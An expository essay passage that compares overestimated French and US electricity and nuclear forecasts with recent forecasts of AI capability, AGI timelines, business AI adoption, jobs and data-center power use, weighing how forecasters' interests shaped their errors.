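The national planning bureau got its demand estimates from Électricité de France (EDF), the state monopoly that would build the plants, because nobody else had the data and models. Bernard Laponche, a nuclear physicist who sat on the bureau's energy commission for a trade union, told Aykut that EDF announced France would need a trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000. When the commission's chairman asked for an explanation, Laponche said, EDF's director, Marcel Boiteux, offered to have the computer code delivered by truck.

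EDF's forecasts relied on the elasticity of electricity use, which is the growth rate of electricity use divided by that of the economy. If the economy grows by 4% a year, an elasticity of 1.5 makes electricity use 4.3 times as large after 25 years, while an elasticity of 1 makes it only 2.7 times as large. According to Aykut, EDF consistently set the elasticity too high while it was arguing with the finance ministry for a faster nuclear program.

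According to Louis Puiseux, who ran EDF's forecasting, the commission's chairman privately suggested that EDF could raise the elasticity by selling harder. Puiseux wrote that the figures became "political action variables" rather than simply facts to be measured. EDF did sell harder, with a campaign for electric homes under the slogan "all electric, all nuclear". Laponche and Puiseux were recalling events years later, but the campaign was public.

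The campaign seems to have worked for a while. French electricity use grew by about 5.3% a year from 1975 to 1985, while American growth had dropped to about 3%. France was also catching up from a lower level of use, so EDF's campaign doesn't explain the whole difference. French growth fell to about 2.4% a year after 1985.

EDF didn't abandon any reactor orders, and by 1985 it had built or ordered 54 of the 58 ordinary reactors that France would eventually operate. The 58 have a capacity of about 64 GW. PEON's last reports had projected 158 GW for 2000, about 2.5 times too high. The AEC's 1974 forecasts for the United States were 9 to 14 times too high, but PEON's reports came out several years later, which makes France's forecast look better by comparison. In early 1979 the US government expected 340 GW, which was 3.5 times too high. About 40 GW of PEON's total was to come from breeders,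 but France built only one large breeder, Superphénix, and closed it before 2000. Without breeders, PEON's forecast was less than twice what EDF built.

A government can decide how many reactors to build, but it has much less control over how much electricity people use. That is why commitment can improve a capacity forecast without improving the demand forecast behind it. If EDF's 64 GW ran at 75% of full output, they would produce

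$$64 \times 8.76 \times 0.75 \approx 420$$

billion kilowatt-hours a year, almost all the electricity that France used in 2000. The full 158 GW would have produced about 1,040 billion, or 2.4 times what the country used. Had the state carried out its whole plan, the capacity forecast would have been perfect and the waste enormous.

Global Chance argues that the surplus has lasted and held back energy saving and renewable power. France has exported a good deal of the extra electricity, which has recovered some of the cost.

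France had other forecasts. In the 1970s Bertrand Château and Bruno Lapillonne, two engineers in Grenoble, developed an end-use model called MEDEE. Other researchers, close to the anti-nuclear movement, calculated that the country could in principle run entirely on renewable energy. The government began including MEDEE in its official forecasts only in the 1980s, when most of the reactors were already built or on order.

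### Bias or common error?

Forecasters without a stake in nuclear power mostly did no better on total energy use than those with one, which suggests that such a stake didn't cause the high forecasts. The EPA, which had criticized the breeder analysis, published a low-growth case in 1973 that was 62% too high for 2000, while the lowest of the three projections the AEC was using soon afterward was 38% too high. Dupree and West at the Interior Department and the academics Hudson and Jorgenson had no evident nuclear stake either, and their forecasts were among the worst.

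Forecasters also continued to overestimate demand after the nuclear boom. The western utilities that Carvallo and colleagues studied did so in the mid-2000s, though they were not trying to justify reactors. A utility can still profit from building other plants, however. The California Energy Commission, which had long promoted efficiency, found that its forecasts since 1988 had also generally been too high, though usually by 5% or less.

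Opponents of nuclear power overshot too. Cochran and colleagues thought it conservative to assume that electricity demand in 2020 would be no more than half the AEC's projection. Half of that projection was still more than seven times the 1975 level, and actual use only about doubled. They were just as optimistic about the technologies they preferred. They cited projections of 80 to 400 GW of geothermal power in 2000, but the country had only about 3 GW that year. They also cited a government panel's estimate that solar energy could supply 20% of electricity in 2020. Under the demand projection behind that estimate, 20% was three times as much electricity as the whole country used in 1975. Fusion was to supply another 8%, according to the AEC.

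The evidence of bias is stronger for forecasts of nuclear power than for forecasts of energy demand. Two of the Ford Foundation's scenarios fell on either side of what reactors produced in 2000, while the nuclear agencies' figures were many times too high. The Ford staff favored conservation, and their scenarios described possible choices rather than predictions, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if nearly everyone made the same error about demand and the promoters of nuclear power made a further error about reactors.

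That idea can be written as

$$e_i = c + b_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where *e* is a forecaster's error, *c* is the error common to everyone, *b* is the lean that comes from that forecaster's interests, and *ε* is luck. Comparing two groups who forecast the same thing at the same time removes *c* and leaves the difference in their leans.

Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the forecaster's own case. Cochran and colleagues found that all seven of the AEC's main breeder assumptions favored the breeder. If the assumptions had been independent and each equally likely to err either way, the chance of all seven favoring the breeder would have been 1 in 128. However, they weren't fully independent, and opponents of the breeder judged them.

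The manufacturers that sold reactors at fixed prices in the 1960s, however, seem to have believed their own forecasts. They ended up paying about half the real cost of those reactors. They may have accepted some losses to win a market, but they probably didn't expect losses that large.

The breakup of the AEC is not a clean test of whether an institution's stake in nuclear power shaped its forecasts. ERDA lowered the bottom of its nuclear range for 2000 by a quarter within weeks of taking over, but it had inherited the breeder program and so was still a promoter, and utilities were cancelling reactors at the same time. A cleaner test would compare published forecasts with private estimates, such as those investigators later found at the Washington Public Power Supply System, or use forecasts that opposing groups paid for together. Ascher has proposed studying whether joint funding makes forecasts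 more credible. Seattle's *Energy 1990*, which the city commissioned to settle an environmental group's lawsuit, came fairly close to that arrangement.

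## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Many of the people who forecast AI progress stand to gain from what they predict, as the nuclear agencies did, but their errors so far have gone in both directions. Researchers and practiced forecasters mostly expected AI to pass hard tests and solve famous mathematical problems later than it did. Forecasts by company leaders and in the best-known detailed scenario were mostly too early about when AI would take over whole jobs or speed up its own development. Forecasts of test scores a year ahead have been fairly accurate, and most of their errors were underestimates.

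### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity and related technologies. The 169 participants were subject experts or "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts.

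One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which met the gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

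A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

$$(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95, \qquad (1-0.086)^2 \approx 0.84$$

The experts and the superforecasters both did badly, since a forecast of 50% would have earned a Brier score of 0.25. Their scores were similar, but the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, a difference that matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to prepare for it.

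One surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But language models' scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) also surprised both groups.

| Question | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
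| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. That was 32 to 60 times the actual 0.01 million, a larger ratio than the IAEA's for nuclear capacity.

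### Famous open problems

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In the fall of 2023 the team questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent saw four of 39 tasks and gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for each. The team fitted a curve to each respondent's three points for a task and averaged the curves.

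In the hardest mathematical task, an AI system receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do this within 27 years, by around 2050, which was later than for any other listed task. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house ten years earlier.

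In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in the proof-checking language Lean. The next day, mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

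The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not strictly meet the survey's milestone, because it involved more human input than the wording allows. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and credited Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. However, the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Even if AI needed another ten years to do such work unaided, the researchers' date would still be about 14 years too late.

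Respondents whose median was 27 years may still have thought three years possible. But other forecasters, who had more recent information and were asked about an easier milestone, were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces FRI's standing panel of 339 experts. In August and September 2025, FRI asked them for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 from the 277 experts who replied. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The Riemann proof came about 14 months after the survey.

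Some of those low numbers were due more to prize rules than to mathematics. Several respondents pointed out that an award must come at least two years after publication, and concluded that the early dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do. Others argued from base rates, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. A base rate is a good starting point if the solvers stay the same, but the question raised the possibility that AI would solve the problems instead.

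LEAP's respondents also quoted two authorities whose predictions can now be checked. In January 2025 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would solve it within "a year or year and a half". The year and a half ended in July 2026, and a solution appeared two months later, from a rival company. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems. Hassabis's prediction was much closer than the neutral president's, even though he had a product to sell.

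Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics at every horizon from a few months to several decades. Williams reports that even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters on FRI's panel gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

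### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters do better when they have a recent score to work from and are predicting only a year ahead. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 how well the best models would do by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
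|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model around the time of the survey helped make the FrontierMath forecast strikingly accurate. That model alone raised the score to 24%. On Cybench, some respondents guessed that companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where the forecast was clearly too high, some respondents reasoned that scores usually rise quickly to the maximum once they pass the middle of the range.

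The respondents also forecast the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. They thought it likely that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would rise from low to medium, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. Since OpenAI assigns the ratings, the respondents were predicting the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

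The experts on FRI's panel were less accurate about a harder programming test. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 14% during 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

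The test had only 15 problems. According to a comment on the post, GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them. A score of 33% on so few problems has a standard error of about 12 percentage points from chance alone. The experts' forecasts were too low, but by less than the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks suggests.

### METR's task lengths

The AI forecast that most resembles the 7% rule is a trend from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, using the time that a skilled person would need:

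1. Collect software tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and time experts doing them.
2. Let an AI agent attempt each task several times.
3. Fit a curve to the model's success rate against the human time.
4. Read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is its 50% time horizon.

The curve has roughly the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

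where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes.

In March 2025 METR's researchers reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in the last year. The best model then had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Doubling every seven months, that would have reached one hour by May 2026. METR's estimate that month for Anthropic's Mythos was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is three times the extrapolated figure and implies a doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough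 because METR has revised its tasks since 2025, but progress was clearly faster than the long-run trend.

FRI had just asked its panel about the same number. On April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters said 3.5 and the public said 3. Extending the seven-month trend to the end of December gives

$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

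The experts' forecast matched what the old trend implied, whether or not they used the trend to make it. Mythos nearly reached the forecast level before the survey closed.

Their longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability only by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would last more than three years if AI reached eight hours at the end of 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, even the slower trend, with a doubling every seven months, reaches eight hours in early 2027. Unlike the planners of the 1970s, who wrongly assumed that their trend would continue, these experts seem to have assumed that the trend would break, although the data showed no sign of it.

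The trend could still break. It depends on companies training models with ever more computing power, and AI 2027, which forecasts fast progress, expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. It also says that AI may speed up AI research, which would make the trend steeper. Measurement is a more immediate problem. Timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive, and because there are few long tasks, the top end of the curve depends on a handful of results.

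Unlike electricity's share of energy, task length has no ceiling at 100%, so forecasters can't use arithmetic alone to work out where growth must stop. Even if the trend continues, it may mean less than it appears to, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tidy tasks give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines.

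### Predictions that came too early

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

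The figure depends on how they average. The version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong gives 58–66% when the authors combine categories of prediction, and a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they count each prediction separately. All of these are below 100%, so the scenario was too fast on any of them. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become

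$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. This is a modest error for such a bold forecast, but the test covers only the easy part. Nearly everything that made the scenario famous happens in 2027.

The authors graded their own predictions, which is less of a worry because they did not give themselves full marks. One grader explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that one of the lowest scores, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a change in their estimate of how large the effect had been to begin with. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has no ties to the authors, sorts the predictions into six grades, but it uses the authors' grading as one of its reference points.

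FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that studied the authors' models before publication, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. During 2025 three of the authors moved toward FutureSearch's later dates, and in early 2026 two of them moved back toward earlier ones. Revisions in both directions are a better sign than the IAEA's revisions to its forecasts for 2000, which all went the same way.

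Leaders of AI companies have a worse record on dated predictions. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026. The Olympiad medal was the only hit. The misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
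- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

All four forecasts were too early. Hinton was a university researcher who also worked at Google, and the other three forecasters run AI companies. Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site picks the most publicized ones, which are likely to be the boldest. Grading them as hits or misses also hides how early they were, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just like one that never comes true.

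Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made another well-known set of predictions in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His main prediction was that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness (2026)*, a scorecard from mid-2026, left that prediction open. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from March 2026, found that his clearest miss was revenue, which it put at no more than $60 billion a year, compared with his forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026.

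Some predictions of what AI could *not* do also failed. One of the ten forecasts for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was that AI could not, without special help, play Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By August, its author thought progress had already proved the forecast wrong. A Claude model had finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and a newer one finished another in June in about 50 hours.

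### When forecasters expect AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so forecasts of its date are partly forecasts of different things.

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported, in *"It's Soon"*, that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a severe test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts something easier called "Minimal AGI", and has used the term to mean a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In November 2026 Digg reported, in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*, that Legg provisionally put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

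| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | The cognitive abilities of a typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–29 |
| FRI's experts, spring 2026 | A system that beats the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
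| AI researchers, fall 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |

Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. Hassabis's standard is at least as demanding as the panel's in some ways, yet his date is about 20 years earlier, so they also disagree about the pace of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the 50% date is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, so a straight line between the two points gives about 2057.

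The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had earlier asked panelists a similar question, about what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030. It first reported the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for "rapid," the fastest. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks it almost impossible that most of them will. After a critic pointed this out, FRI revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

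Small changes in wording moved the AI researchers' forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of doing every task, and the answer was 17. They asked others for the probability by given years, and those answers implied a wait of 34 years. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. Neither date can be checked yet, but the two events are nearly the same, so the dates can't both be good forecasts.

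The same survey's forecast of when machines will be able to do every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year drop came within 14 months, most of them after ChatGPT's launch. So the researchers are revising in one direction, as the nuclear forecasters did, but toward faster progress instead of slower.

### Who makes the forecasts and what they gain

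Company leaders have the most obvious interest in predicting that AGI is near, because it helps them raise money and recruit, and a missed date seems to do them little harm. They also know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. Hassabis's forecast about Navier–Stokes suggests that this knowledge can help a lot when the claim is narrow and concerns work already under way. Company leaders' claims about all code or all human intelligence have been much less accurate.

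AI safety researchers gain attention and funding when danger seems close. Many also think preparing too late is far worse than preparing too early, much as utilities feared shortages more than surpluses. In early 2022, two of them publicly disagreed about the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano put it at about 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at no less than 16%, both well above the 2.3% that superforecasters later gave.

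Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analyzed mostly shared the safety community's outlook. Half expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction. The half who expected these machines later did slightly better on the 2025 questions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that higher scores bring AGI closer, so accurate benchmark forecasts may be weak evidence that a person's AGI forecasts are accurate.

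In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Across all subjects, experts in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, though many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which suit such rules.

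Skeptics have interests too, though less obvious ones. A mathematician or professional forecaster may not welcome the idea that a machine will soon do their work. Superforecasters also have good reason to be cautious, because most dramatic events that people ask about don't happen. That caution made their 2022 AI forecasts worse, and they seem to have recognized this, since by spring 2026 they expected AGI and AI that could complete eight-hour tasks earlier than the experts did.

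Some forecasters have a financial stake in what they forecast. The State of AI Report, which an AI investor compiles, counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 yearly predictions from 2018 to 2025. The forecasters chose how hard to make the predictions, stated no probabilities and graded the results themselves, so nobody can tell whether 48% is good.

The interests are clearest in forecasts of AI's own forecasting ability. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026, FRI described superforecasters as bullish about AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters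 Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full survey showed something very different.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July FRI announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled people on its test. De Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, but by then was working with an AI forecasting company. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. That gap is too small to distinguish from chance, and is down from 20 points in spring 2025. Cowen's forecast therefore looks about right and Silver's far too slow, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

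## Forecasts of AI use, data centers and public opposition

Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI improved faster in the 18 months to October 2026 than nearly everyone had forecast. Forecasts of how many businesses would use AI have been much more accurate. Most firms still see no effect from AI on their jobs or productivity, though their executives expect one soon. How much AI is used matters more to utilities than how capable it is, because they recover the cost of a power station only if customers buy its electricity.

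### Businesses and workers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks and whether they expect to use it within the next six months. Together, the answers to the second question give a forecast with a date and a number, which is rare in arguments about AI adoption.

| Forecast made | For | Share of firms expected to use AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
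| Winter 2023–24 | Early fall 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
| Start of 2025 | Mid-2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 | 22.7% | 25.0% |

The first two outcomes come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. The first is calculated from the note's growth figures. The third comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also gives the next forecast, that 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI in six months.

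Firms slightly overestimated AI use in 2024 and slightly underestimated it in 2026. But they were forecasting only six months ahead, and assuming no change would have been more accurate at least once. About 5.4% of firms used AI when they made the first forecast, so that assumption would have missed by 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.9.

The last row isn't comparable with the others. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and measured use jumped from about 10% to 18%. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The 25% figure probably comes from the new wording, while firms made their forecast under the old wording, so the change could explain some of the 2.3-point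 surprise.

The same survey has already misled people about the trend. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. The dip was probably noise. Under the broader question, use at companies with at least 250 employees later rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

Forecasts of "AI adoption" also need to specify whose adoption they mean. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI in some way. Allen attributes most of the difference to firm size. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the largest 0.9% employ more than half of all workers and use AI the most. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for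 an AI product by September 2026. A forecast that half of businesses would use AI by the end of 2026 would therefore be right on one measure and far too high on another.

Workers' use of AI is growing quickly from a low level. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026, and another 37% used it less often, some only a few times a year. The daily share was twice the 8% that Allen cites from Gallup's mid-2025 survey.

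### Profits, productivity and jobs

Wider use of AI has not yet brought much measurable economic gain. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effects on employment and productivity to be small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI, so the pickup shouldn't count as evidence for forecasts of an AI boom.

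*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest dated forecast, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees instead expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

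A 0.7% cut to the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls would be about 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month for three years. Goldman Sachs estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affected. That is about a third of the pace the executives expect, though the two figures cover different countries and industries.

When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their total employment over the past six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These are percentages of firms, not workers, so deep job cuts at a few large employers would barely change them.

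Layoff announcements are an even rougher guide. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A forecast that extended the trend in May would have been badly wrong by October. Layoff counts also miss jobs that companies never filled. So far the larger effect has been on construction, where Goldman estimates that work exposed to data centers has added 319,000 jobs above the normal trend since 2022.

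Economists expect AI to boost growth modestly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors, reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) counts 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public among the respondents. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. It's too early to score these forecasts, and even the outcome may not show who was right about AI, because ordinary recessions and recoveries move growth by much more than half a percentage point.

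### When the internet was going to use half the grid

Companies are nevertheless building data centers for a much larger AI industry, and utilities have to forecast how much electricity those buildings will use. Utilities faced a similar problem in May 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within ten years.

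Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was too high by a factor of about eight. By 2002 they were using the episode as an example of how analysts and journalists spread bad numbers, a subject that Berkeley Lab's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002) describes.

Data centers did grow fast at first. Their electricity use rose by nearly 90% between 2000 and 2005 and by 24% between 2005 and 2010, according to the laboratory's 2016 usage report. Together that is a factor of about 2.4. Huber and Mills had needed a factor of about six to get from 8% to half. So they overestimated growth, but the error in their starting point was larger. (They also counted computers in homes and offices, which makes the comparison rough, but nothing brought the total anywhere near half.)

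After 2010, electricity use by US data centers almost stopped growing, although the number of servers was still rising. Berkeley Lab (2016) reported that data centers used just under 2% of US electricity. Koomey explains in *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* that nearly all the growth in server shipments went to very large data centers, which keep their machines busy and therefore need fewer for the same work.

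The laboratory then assumed that data centers' electricity use would stay nearly flat, and projected 73 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) for 2020, up 4% from 2014. It later estimated that they used 192 TWh in 2024. The people who had exposed the exaggerated forecast had failed to foresee this growth. If use rose steadily from around 70 TWh in 2017 to around 175 TWh in 2023, it would have passed 110 TWh in 2020. The true figure may be lower, because growth sped up toward the end of that period, but the projection was probably too low.

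### Forecasts for 2030

Recent forecasts start from two kinds of evidence. Berkeley Lab starts from equipment. In Shehabi, Smith and colleagues' (2024) *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* and its update, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' (2026) *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the calculation is roughly

$$E = \text{PUE} \times \sum_i N_i P_i \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}$$

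where *N* is the number of machines of each type, *P* is the average power each one draws, and PUE is the ratio of the whole building's electricity use to that of the computers inside. The number of machines comes from market researchers' forecasts of chip and server shipments.

*Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the utilities' research institute EPRI, bases its three scenarios on how many planned and ongoing data center projects are finished by 2030. The low scenario includes most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all projects in those two groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

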